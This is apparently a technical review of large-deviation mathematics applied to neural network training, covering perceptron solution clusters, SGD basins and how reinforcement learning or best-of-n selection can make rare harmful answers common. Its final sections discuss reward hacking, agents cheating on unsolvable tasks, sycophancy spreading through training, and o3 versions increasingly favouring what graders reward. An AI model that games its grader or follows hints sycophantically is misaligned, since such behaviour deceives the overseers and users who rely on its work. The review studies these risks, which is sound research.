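A trained network is not a random draw from all possible weights. Bayesian theory takes account of the training data by giving more probability to weights that fit them, which turns the prior distribution into a posterior. Papagiannouli and colleagues weight each network by $e^{-nL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is half the sum of its squared errors on the training data. Up to a constant, the rate function becomes

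$$I_{\text{post}}(h)=\min_{\kappa}\Big[L(h)+\tfrac12\,h^{\top}\kappa^{-1}h+J(\kappa)\Big].$$

This is exponential tilting with the training error as the score. The posterior concentrates where the sum is smallest, so a kernel can be exponentially rare among random networks but typical among those that fit the data. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the kernel that minimises the sum differs from the typical random one unless all training labels are zero. They interpret this change as feature learning, because the network's internal representation depends on the data.

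Bassetti and colleagues reach the opposite result for convolutional networks. In their theorem, the covariance has the same rate function before and after conditioning on data, which they describe as a sign of the "laziness" of very wide networks. The two results are compatible because Bassetti and colleagues weight each network by a likelihood that does not become sharper as $n$ grows. A fixed error $L$ then adds only $L/n$ to the rate function, which vanishes in the limit. The data affect the exponents only if each example's influence grows with the network.

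Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation, show a similar contrast. According to *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024), their rate function depends explicitly on the training inputs and labels in a wide limit that allows feature learning, but not in the ordinary "lazy" limit.

Papagiannouli and colleagues tested the posterior theory on a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and six training points from a function that steps from 0 to 1. They sampled the output at an input well outside the training data, where large-deviation theory and the Gaussian approximation give noticeably different predictions. The outputs had a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187, close to the large-deviation prediction. With ordinary weighting, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation was 1.977.

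The reduction in spread is weaker evidence for kernel selection than it appears, because multiplying the exponent by 128 would shrink the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{128}$, from 1.977 to 0.175, even with a fixed kernel. The shift in the mean is better evidence, but it is only about a third of the smaller standard deviation.

The posterior results are still the most relevant to safety. A developer might worry that a network could fit all its training data yet give an extreme output on a particular new input. The posterior rate function gives an exponent for the probability of this event, a bad outcome of training that the training error does not reveal. However, the developer would have to specify the input and output in advance, and the probability is for networks sampled from the posterior, whereas ordinary training may favour different ones. The theorems also keep the training set fixed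 as the network grows, but developers of large models usually increase both.

The researchers have other goals. Papagiannouli and colleagues want to explain feature learning and the implicit bias of wide networks towards some functions over others. Bassetti and colleagues want a quantitative theory of atypical fluctuations and hope to extend it to transformers, the networks used in current language models.

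### Noise during training

Macci and colleagues call large deviations during training "a largely open problem" for wide networks. More is known about a network of fixed size that learns in small steps. Its usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates from a few examples in which direction the loss falls fastest and moves the weights $\theta$ that way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\hat g_t .$$

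Here $\hat g_t$ is the noisy estimate of the gradient, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. Noise occasionally carries the weights uphill, out of one valley of the loss and into another. The quantity that grows is $1/\eta$. With smaller steps, the noise averages out more, so such climbs become rarer.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, calculated where the weights spend their time if training continues indefinitely with a constant step size. They assign a cost to every possible path $\gamma$ through the space of weights. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a loss $f$, the cost is

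$$S[\gamma]=\int\frac{\|\dot\gamma(t)+\nabla f(\gamma(t))\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt ,$$

and the probability of staying near the path is about $e^{-S/\eta}$. A path that follows the gradient downhill costs nothing. The cheapest way up is the same path in reverse, for which $\dot\gamma=\nabla f$. The integrand is then $2\|\nabla f\|^2/\sigma^2$, and since the loss rises at the rate $\|\nabla f\|^2$, a climb of height $\Delta f$ costs $2\Delta f/\sigma^2$.

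Azizian and colleagues use the costs of all the transitions to derive an energy $E_i$ for each minimum. The long-run share of time that training spends near a minimum is proportional to $e^{-E_i/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With Gaussian noise, $E_i=2f_i/\sigma^2$, where $f_i$ is the loss at the minimum. If $\sigma^2=1$ and one minimum has a loss 0.01 lower than another, training spends about seven times as long near the lower one at a step size of 0.01, and nearly 500 million times as long at a step size of 0.001.

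Other kinds of noise can change the ranking of minima. Experiments on deep networks have found noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. Azizian and colleagues show that, with such noise, a minimum's flatness matters more than its depth, so training may spend most of its time near a minimum that is not the lowest.

In 1,000 runs on a standard two-dimensional test function, the method's final positions matched the predicted distribution. But the function's four minima all have the same loss, so this result provides little evidence about how likely training is to end in minima of different depths.

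In a follow-up, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove that training takes an expected time of about $e^{E/\eta}$ to reach the lowest minimum. Their upper and lower bounds agree on the exponent. The energy $E$ depends on the trap that is hardest to escape among those training may fall into. Even if few runs fall into that trap, they can take so long that they dominate the average, just as rare samples dominated the mean of the product of 100 factors.

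The test function has three minima. Training starts near the middle one and can reach the lowest directly, but it may first fall into the third, which is deeper than the starting point. Over 500 runs at each step size $\eta$, the logarithm of the average time to reach the lowest minimum rose almost linearly with $1/\eta$. A line with the theoretical slope explained 97% of the variation, compared with 99% for the best-fitting line. The times fell into two groups, which roughly corresponded to runs that went directly to the lowest minimum and runs that visited the third minimum first.

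Real training stops long before it settles into a long-run distribution of this kind. Going by the exponent alone, crossing a barrier of height 0.1 takes about $e^{20}$ steps, or nearly 500 million, when $\sigma^2=1$ and the step size is 0.01. A run of a million steps would have only about a 0.2% chance of crossing it, so the starting point would largely determine the outcome. Developers also usually reduce the step size during training, and Azizian and colleagues know of no results that quantify the long-run distribution when the step size shrinks to zero. Their theory also assumes some noise in every direction, which the random choice of training examples cannot provide if the model has more weights than examples.

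Even so, a theory that predicts which basin training ends in would address a safety problem. Ordinary test scores did not show which basin each copy of BERT had ended up in. If one basin contained models with a dangerous behaviour, developers would want to know how often training ends there. With Gaussian noise, however, two minima with the same training loss have the same energy, so the exponent gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Differences in flatness could make one more likely if the noise depends on the loss, but someone would first have to estimate the energies of real networks, which Azizian and colleagues list among the important remaining challenges.

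## What happens when training finds atypical solutions?

A rate function describes how rare an outcome is under one particular distribution, but training may draw outcomes from a different one. The binary perceptron, whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, showed physicists how much this matters. Their calculations correctly described almost all of its solutions and suggested that no practical algorithm could find any. Simple algorithms succeeded anyway because they reach a tiny minority of solutions that the calculations did not cover.

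### The problem and its symmetric version

As in Obuchi and Kabashima's study, the perceptron has $N$ weights and must reproduce coin-flip labels for $\alpha N$ random inputs. Reversing the sign of every input labelled $-1$ turns all the labels into $+1$, so a weight vector $w$ is a solution if every input $\xi$ satisfies

$$w\cdot\xi\ \ge\ \kappa\sqrt N ,$$

with $\kappa=0$. A positive $\kappa$ demands a safety margin. At $\kappa=0$, solutions typically exist until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.833.

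Mathematicians often prefer a symmetric version with the constraint $|w\cdot\xi|\le\kappa\sqrt N$. If $P_\kappa$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, the average number of solutions is $2^N P_\kappa^{\alpha N}$. In this version the typical number has the same exponent as the average, so solutions typically exist only up to $\alpha=-\ln 2/\ln P_\kappa$, or about 1.815 for $\kappa=1$. In the ordinary version, the typical number is exponentially smaller than the average, which makes proofs much harder.

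### Why almost all solutions are isolated

The distance between two weight vectors is the number of weights in which they differ. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to predict that typical solutions of the ordinary version lie far apart. Later calculations predicted more precisely that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance of $\delta N$, for some fixed fraction $\delta$, a property mathematicians call strong freezing.

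The symmetric version shows why. With 10,000 weights, 10,000 inputs made of $+1$s and $-1$s, and $\kappa=1$, every sum $w\cdot\xi$ must lie between $-100$ and $100$. There are more than $10^{1300}$ solutions. In a typical one, about 140 of the sums are exactly $100$ or $-100$. Flipping any weight moves every sum up or down by 2, roughly at random, so the chance that none of the 140 crosses the limit is about $2^{-140}$, or 1 in $10^{42}$. Even with 10,000 weights to choose from, there is almost no chance that a single flip leads to another solution.

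Flipping $k$ weights gives many more vectors to try, at most $(eN/k)^k$. But it also moves the sums further, so each vector is still a solution with a probability of only about $e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$ for some constant $c$. The drop in probability outweighs the growth in the number of vectors until $k$ is a fixed fraction of $N$.

Physicists compare this landscape to a golf course, where nothing near a hole guides the ball towards it. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should therefore be unable to find a solution, and standard Monte Carlo searches do get stuck.

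### Algorithms that succeed anyway

*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four other algorithms that do not get stuck. They solve the ordinary version up to an $\alpha$ between 0.69 and 0.75, in a time almost proportional to $N$. Two are extremely simple and adjust small whole numbers after each example.

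Baldassi and colleagues found that the solutions these algorithms reached were not isolated. They started from a solution that one of the algorithms had found and walked at random from solution to solution, flipping one weight at a time. The walk travelled a distance proportional to $N$. They also estimated that the number of solutions at each distance from the starting point grew exponentially with $N$.

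A control experiment made this more convincing by showing that the same estimation method could detect an isolated solution. In the teacher–student setting, the theory predicts that the teacher's own weights are as isolated as a typical solution. The method's estimates matched that prediction around the teacher but not around a solution found by an algorithm.

### Reweighting solutions by local entropy

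The standard calculation gives every solution equal weight, so the most numerous kind determines the result. Baldassi and colleagues instead gave more weight to solutions with many neighbours. Let $\mathcal N_d(w)$ be the number of solutions at distance $dN$ from $w$. The logarithm of this number, divided by $N$, is their measure of local entropy. They replaced the count of solutions by

$$\sum_{w\ \text{a solution}}\mathcal N_d(w)^{\,y}.$$

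This is exponential tilting with local entropy as the score. At $y=0$ all solutions have equal weight, and as $y$ grows, the weight shifts toward solutions in the densest regions.

Suppose $e^{300}$ common solutions each have $e^{20}$ other solutions at the chosen distance, and $e^{200}$ unusual solutions each have $e^{70}$. A solution picked uniformly at random is unusual with probability $e^{-100}$. At $y=3$, however, the unusual solutions dominate the sum, contributing $e^{410}$ compared with $e^{360}$ from the common ones.

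The replica method then showed that dense clusters exist at every $\alpha$ below 0.833. Near the centre of a cluster, almost every weight vector is a solution. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, and when $y$ is too large it gives the central solutions a negative entropy, which is impossible. Baldassi and colleagues therefore used the largest $y$ that gave a consistent answer. A related model with a more elaborate replica assumption gave almost the same results.

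Up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.77, local entropy rises steadily with distance from the centre of a cluster. Above that, this pattern breaks down, and Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the dense regions split into separate pieces that algorithms can no longer reach. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, used a different mathematical method and found the breakdown between 0.77 and 0.78. The best current algorithms stop working at around 0.75 to 0.77. These values are close, but that doesn't prove that the breakdown causes the algorithms to fail.

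Baldassi and colleagues also designed a Monte Carlo search that maximizes local entropy instead of minimizing the number of errors. It solved the problem up to an $\alpha$ of at least 0.65 in nearly linear time, whereas ordinary simulated annealing takes exponential time.

In the teacher–student setting, the dense solutions also have a lower generalization error than typical solutions, and their predicted error closely matches that of the solutions one of the simple algorithms finds. A larger network with about ten million binary weights learned all the MNIST training digits and misclassified 1.25% of new ones. Its solution also lay in a large connected cluster, and a random walk away from that solution led to others that generalized less well.

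### What mathematicians have proved about the rare clusters

All of this rested on simulations and the replica method. Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) took a first step towards proof in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*. They showed, apart from one numerical step, that when $\alpha$ is small enough the symmetric version has exponentially many pairs of solutions at any distance proportional to $N$, however small the proportion. Such pairs are necessary for dense clusters but do not prove that they exist.

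Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that for small enough $\alpha$, both versions have a huge connected cluster of solutions. In the symmetric version, a path of single flips that passes only through solutions connects two solutions that differ in every weight. In the ordinary version, the cluster spans at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the greatest possible distance, for any chosen $\varepsilon$. They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in the cluster in time proportional to $N^2$.

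1. Set most of the weights arbitrarily and leave the rest for later rounds.
2. Find the inputs whose partial sums are furthest from zero.
3. Let these inputs vote on each weight in the next block, with every input voting for the sign that would pull its own sum back towards zero.
4. Repeat with fewer inputs and smaller blocks until all the weights are set.

Most weights are arbitrary, so changing one and rerunning the later rounds gives another solution. Abbe and colleagues built their connected paths from such families of solutions.

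They also showed where to find large clusters of solutions at higher densities. A solution that satisfies a stricter limit $\kappa'<\kappa$ has some margin within the original limit. In the example with 10,000 weights, $\kappa'=0.9$ keeps all the sums between $-90$ and 90, so any five weights can flip without breaking the limit of 100. For every $\alpha$ at which such high-margin solutions exist, almost all of them lie in clusters whose diameter is proportional to $N$. But high-margin solutions are extremely rare. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 inputs, solutions with $\kappa'=0.9$ make up about 1 in $4\times10^{33}$ of all solutions with $\kappa=1$.

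Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, counted the solutions around a high-margin solution in the limit of small $\alpha$. If $\kappa$ is above about $1.429\sqrt{-\alpha/\ln\alpha}$, the number of solutions can grow steadily with distance. Below that value the growth reverses at some distance, and below $1.239\sqrt{-\alpha/\ln\alpha}$ there is a range of distances with no solutions. If these small-$\alpha$ formulas are applied at $\alpha=0.01$, the thresholds are 0.067 and 0.058, but solutions exist down to $\kappa$ of around $10^{-30}$. The existence of solutions is therefore a very poor guide to whether an algorithm can find them.

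The formula behind these counts is proved only under the assumption that the entropy concentrates, which is itself unproved. The thresholds come from solving the formula's equations numerically. The best algorithm with a guarantee needs a $\kappa$ proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, which is larger by a logarithmic factor, and nobody has closed this gap.

Barbier and colleagues also explained why the standard replica method had missed the clusters. Its equations contain a parameter that lies between 0 and 1 for typical solutions. The same equations also describe the rare clusters, but at values far above 1, where researchers had no reason to look, and some of them lie on a part of the solution that earlier work had dismissed as unphysical.

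An algorithm may fail even where solutions are densely packed. Barbier (2026) points out in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* that simple Monte Carlo searches fail to move through some regions where solutions have close neighbours. Barbier instead counts chains of solutions, each very close to the next. This non-rigorous calculation predicts a threshold in $\alpha$ below which such chains exist and local algorithms can follow them.

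### The proof of strong freezing

Mathematicians proved in 2021 that almost all solutions of the symmetric version are isolated. Physicists had originally predicted this for the ordinary version, where it remained unproven until October 2026. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved it for both versions at every positive $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt N}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions have no other solution within distance $\delta N$, where the positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ depend on $\alpha$ and the type of constraint.

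The main difficulty was that the fraction of non-isolated solutions has the total number of solutions, $Z$, as its denominator, and nobody can control the fluctuations of $Z$ well in the ordinary version. Gong and Li drew the number of inputs from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of different kinds of constraint independent. Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so it makes any given neighbour less likely to remain a solution and makes $1/Z$ larger. A standard inequality for such opposing effects separates the two, and $Z$ drops out of the calculation. OpenAI's GPT-6 proposed this step.

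The theorem confirms that the typical-case calculation was right about typical solutions. A companion result concerns the solutions that algorithms find. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stable algorithms, whose output changes little when their inputs change slightly. If a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that its solution is isolated approaches zero.

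Together, the two theorems prove that, for Gaussian inputs, every reliable stable algorithm finds atypical solutions. Mathematicians have proved that one early algorithm is stable and expect that several others are too, but they have not proved it. They also do not know whether efficient algorithms stop working at exactly the density where the large connected clusters disappear. In the ordinary version at $\kappa=0$, efficient algorithms work up to about $\alpha=0.75$ in experiments, but the largest $\alpha$ at which anyone has proved that one works is 0.1.

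### Counting solutions and sampling them

"Typical" always means typical under some measure, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Let $A$ be the set of non-isolated solutions. Counting gives it the probability $P_{\text{count}}(A)=|A|/Z$. Training gives it the probability $P_{\text{train}}(A)$ that the algorithm ends at one of its members. For a reliable stable algorithm,

$$P_{\text{count}}(A)\le e^{-c\sqrt N}\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{train}}(A)\to 1 .$$

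Both statements are true of the same perceptron with the same data. The mistake was to infer from the first that training would rarely end in $A$. Self-averaging does not justify that inference, because it only guarantees that the count is much the same for every large training set.

A better algorithm would not make the two measures match. Gong and colleagues cite a proof that, for the symmetric version at any $\alpha$, no stable algorithm can sample solutions even approximately uniformly.

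A claim that nearly all weight settings that fit the training data are harmless would therefore not be enough to show that a trained model is harmless. The developer would also need a limit on how strongly training favours particular solutions. If training makes no solution more than $B$ times as likely as counting does, then

$$P_{\text{train}}(A)\le B\,P_{\text{count}}(A)$$

for every set $A$. In the binary perceptron, $B$ grows at least as fast as $e^{c\sqrt N}$, which makes the limit useless. (Training on a reward changes the measure deliberately.)

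### How much of this carries over to safety?

The perceptron shows that training can find atypical solutions, but it gives no reason to expect training to favour dangerous ones. The rare solutions here are robust, generalize better than typical ones, and are easy to reach because they are dense and well connected. A harmful solution would not have these advantages merely by being rare, and the theorem on stable algorithms suggests that an isolated one would be hard to find.

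The model is also tiny compared with a language model, and the theorems concern random data. The dense clusters affect ordinary generalization error, which is an average, but this work does not measure whether solutions in those clusters behave differently from typical ones on a few rare inputs.

The theorists also had clear evidence that something was missing, because programs were solving the problem in nearly linear time when theory suggested it was intractable. The first of these algorithms dates from 2006, and the explanation came in 2015. Researchers might have no such evidence when a model has a rare dangerous behaviour.

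### Do deep networks have similar regions?

Most deep networks have continuous weights, so the natural way to measure a set of solutions is by volume rather than by count. The analogue of a dense cluster is a flat minimum, a region in which the weights can change without raising the training loss much. Unlike a dense cluster of binary solutions, a flat minimum might contain most of the volume of all solutions. If so, the solutions that training finds in flat minima could be typical.

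According to the volume hypothesis, deep learning works because most of the volume in weight space with low training error belongs to networks that generalize well. The direct test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data, then compare it with one trained by stochastic gradient descent. Peleg and Hein did this with at most 32 training examples in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), and the randomly drawn networks generalized less well. Other researchers used simulation methods from molecular dynamics on larger training sets and found that typical solutions often did as well as trained networks, or better.

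Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that training set size explained the conflict. They studied three image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. Drawing weights at random would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm walks through the space of weights and accepts a move from a combination with estimated count $g$ to one with estimated count $g'$ with probability $\min(1,g/g')$. This rule makes it visit rare combinations about as often as common ones, and it corrects its estimates as it goes.

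The advantage of gradient training over a typical solution generally shrank as the training set grew. So with little data, training finds atypically good solutions, as in the binary perceptron, and with more data it finds solutions closer to typical ones. But the networks and training sets were very small, and the comparison covers only average test accuracy, which can hide differences in behaviour. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, had almost the same accuracy but behaved very differently on unusual sentences.

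In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of neural networks, randomly drawn solutions generalize better as the network becomes deeper but worse as it becomes wider.

The evidence that flatness itself causes good generalization is mixed. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) favours the view that noise draws gradient descent towards regions of high local entropy, but describes the link between flatness and generalization as subtle. One problem is that many measures of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it changes these measures but leaves the network's outputs the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites theory and experiments in which sharp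 minima generalize well, and others in which flatter minima did worse.

The most relevant evidence from language models concerns weights close to those of a trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size. For several models of up to 8 billion parameters, selecting the best 50 of many randomly changed versions and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

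These regions resemble the perceptron's dense clusters in that good settings are close together and easy to find. But the settings within a region can behave differently. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this specialization increased with model size. Gan and Isola measured it on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, none of which tested for dangerous behaviour.

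## How can optimization or a change of inputs make a rare behaviour common?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, which gives it a probability for every possible answer to a prompt. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer that was extremely rare after the first stage can be common after the second, and in an idealized case a short formula gives the size of the change. Rare behaviour can also become common without any change to the model if people start sending it different prompts, and much of the same mathematics applies.

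### A reward with a penalty for change

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to some prompt before reinforcement learning, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from this base model, because the reward is never a perfect measure of what they want. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

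which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat. Training then aims to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

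$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is an exponential tilting of the base distribution, with the reward as the score and $1/\beta$ as the strength of the tilt.

Suppose a harmful answer has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{1/\beta}$:

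| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of the harmful answer at the optimum | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.0724 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the harmful answer has become more than 20,000 times as common, even though the divergence is only 0.19 nats.

The increase is also easy to miss until late. If $1/\beta$ rises steadily from 0 to 20, a test of 1,000 answers a quarter of the way through would still have an 86% chance of containing no harmful answers. By about 70% of the way, half of all answers would be harmful.

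A high reward is not enough to cause this. The harmful answer must score better than the alternatives. If 10% of the base model's ordinary answers also earned a reward of 1, tilting would favour them equally, and the harmful answer could never rise above about one in 100,000, however weak the penalty. More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the base model gives an answer scoring at least as well as $y$. Then $Z\ge q\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so

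$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\le\frac1q .$$

Tasks that an honest agent can't complete, like many of those in ExploitGym, are therefore especially risky to train on. If a developer trained agents on them, only cheating would earn a reward, so the share $q$ would be the base rate of cheating, and the limit would allow cheating to reach 100%.

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, and real training may stop far short of it. Reinforcement learning works from sampled answers, and a run that samples 10,000 of them has only a 1% chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer. If that answer is never sampled, training can't reward it directly, but it could still become more likely because all of a network's answers depend on the same weights.

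### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also optimize without any training, by sampling $n$ answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score. If a harmful answer with base probability $p$ outscores all others, this procedure returns it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n\le np .$$

If a behaviour appears in a single sample with probability $p=10^{-6}$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n=100$ independent samples is about 1 in 10,000. Reaching 50% would take about 693,000 samples. Best-of-$n$ selection can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely, because the answer must appear among the $n$ samples to be selected, and the chance of that is at most $np$.

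The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ selection follows from a short calculation. Rank each answer by the share $u$ of the base distribution that scores below it. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample, and the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

$$\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

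If answers can tie, the true divergence is at most this large. The limit is 3.6 nats for $n=100$ and 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$.

Divergence from the base model is a poor guide to the probability of any particular rare event. Best-of-100 sampling can be up to 3.6 nats from the base model and give the harmful answer once in 10,000 times. The tilted distribution with $\beta\approx0.077$ is also 3.6 nats away, but in the example above it gives the harmful answer 31% of the time.

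### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage when the reward is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty succeeds depends on how often the reward is wrong by a very large amount. The paper treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true utility $U$ and an error $V$.

If the error has a light tail, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, optimal training with a weak enough penalty achieves arbitrarily high utility. The reason is clearest when utility and error are independent under the base model. The tilting factor then splits into two parts,

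$$e^{(U+V)/\beta}=e^{U/\beta}\,e^{V/\beta}.$$

If $e^{V/\beta}$ has a finite average, the second part changes only the distribution of errors, so utility rises exactly as it would if the reward were correct.

If the error has a heavy tail, the average of $e^{V/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no optimum exists. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. If training moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of all probability to answers whose error exceeds $t$, the average reward rises by about $2\varepsilon t$, while the KL divergence rises by at most $2\varepsilon\ln t$ nats. With $t$ equal to one million and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the average error rises from 2 to about 2,000, and the divergence rises by less than 0.03 nats. By raising $t$ and lowering $\varepsilon$, training can increase the average reward without limit while keeping the divergence close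 to zero, however strong the penalty is.

The answers that gain probability in this example have large errors but only average utility, so the model becomes no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. They adapted a search method to examine the tails of reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and the results were consistent with light tails. They warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data and could affect future sources of reward.

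A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but the harmful answer in the first example still reached 99.8% with such a reward. If that answer's true utility is terrible, its error must be large. Utility and error are then not independent, so the reassuring calculation for light tails, which assumes independence, doesn't apply. A developer would need to know how errors relate to harm as well as how large they get.

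### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

A grader doesn't have to favour a behaviour for training to make it more common. The behaviour only has to occur more often in answers that score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how fast this happens. Give each answer a score $s$ for some trait, such as flattery, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. Because $\omega$ averages to 1, the average trait score changes by

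$$\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

This is the main term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. (A second term is needed for traits that belong to the model's internal activity, because the same answer can then have a different score after the step.)

Suppose an answer shows a behaviour with probability $p$. The covariance is then $p(\bar\omega-1)$, where $\bar\omega$ is the average factor for answers that show the behaviour. If $p$ is zero, the step can't increase it. If $p$ is one in a million, a step that doubles it adds only another one in a million, but twenty doublings in a row would make the behaviour common.

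Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four options and a hint such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. To measure sycophancy, they asked each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether the model's answer followed the change.

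When the hints in training were right at least half of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints in training, hints in the test had almost no influence on its answers by the end of training. Copying a hint that is right half of the time is more accurate than guessing among four options, so answers that followed hints earned more reward. The summed covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that the hint always decides the answer.

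The equation also tracked internal features of a second model over 20 training steps. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated with low reward generally became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A trait's initial correlation with reward therefore helps predict whether the trait will increase or decrease, but not how it will change over the whole of training.

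This describes a change after it has happened rather than predicting it, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the step. It also relies on sampled answers, about 2,000 per step in the sycophancy measurement, so it misses rare behaviours just as ordinary testing does.

Selection isn't always the main cause when a trait becomes more or less common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies methods that train a model on its own answers, sometimes after choosing among several candidates by a score. If $\eta(s)$ is the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned, choosing higher scores should increase misalignment where $\eta$ rises with $s$ and reduce it where $\eta$ falls. In most of the experiments $\eta$ was nearly flat, varying by less than ten percentage points, and training without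 selection had equal or larger effects. The paper attributes most of the change to the way the labelling process altered the training data. In one reward hacking case where $\eta$ did vary, the selection-based prediction held.

### Selection for reward-seeking

The trait of working out what a grader rewards and providing it could be useful on almost any graded task. A model with this trait would behave well when the grader rewards what developers intend, and badly otherwise.

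*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out less likely. The boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line when initial likelihood and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales.

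Training in varied environments could make a rare strategy common, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy that works in all of them but starts out a million times less likely than each trick. Each training step takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds there by 1.1. After 200 steps in a single environment, the general strategy is still a million times less likely than the trick that works there. If the steps are divided equally among ten environments, each trick gains from only 20 of them, but the general strategy gains from all 200. Its weight relative to each trick grows by a factor of $1.1^{180}$, or about 28 million, and the model now uses it about 97% of the time.

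*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a large model. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Pleasing the grader and doing the task properly normally call for the same behaviour, so the researchers made the two goals conflict. They trained each version further on synthetic documents stating that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another. Later versions showed a stronger tendency to do what the grader favoured.

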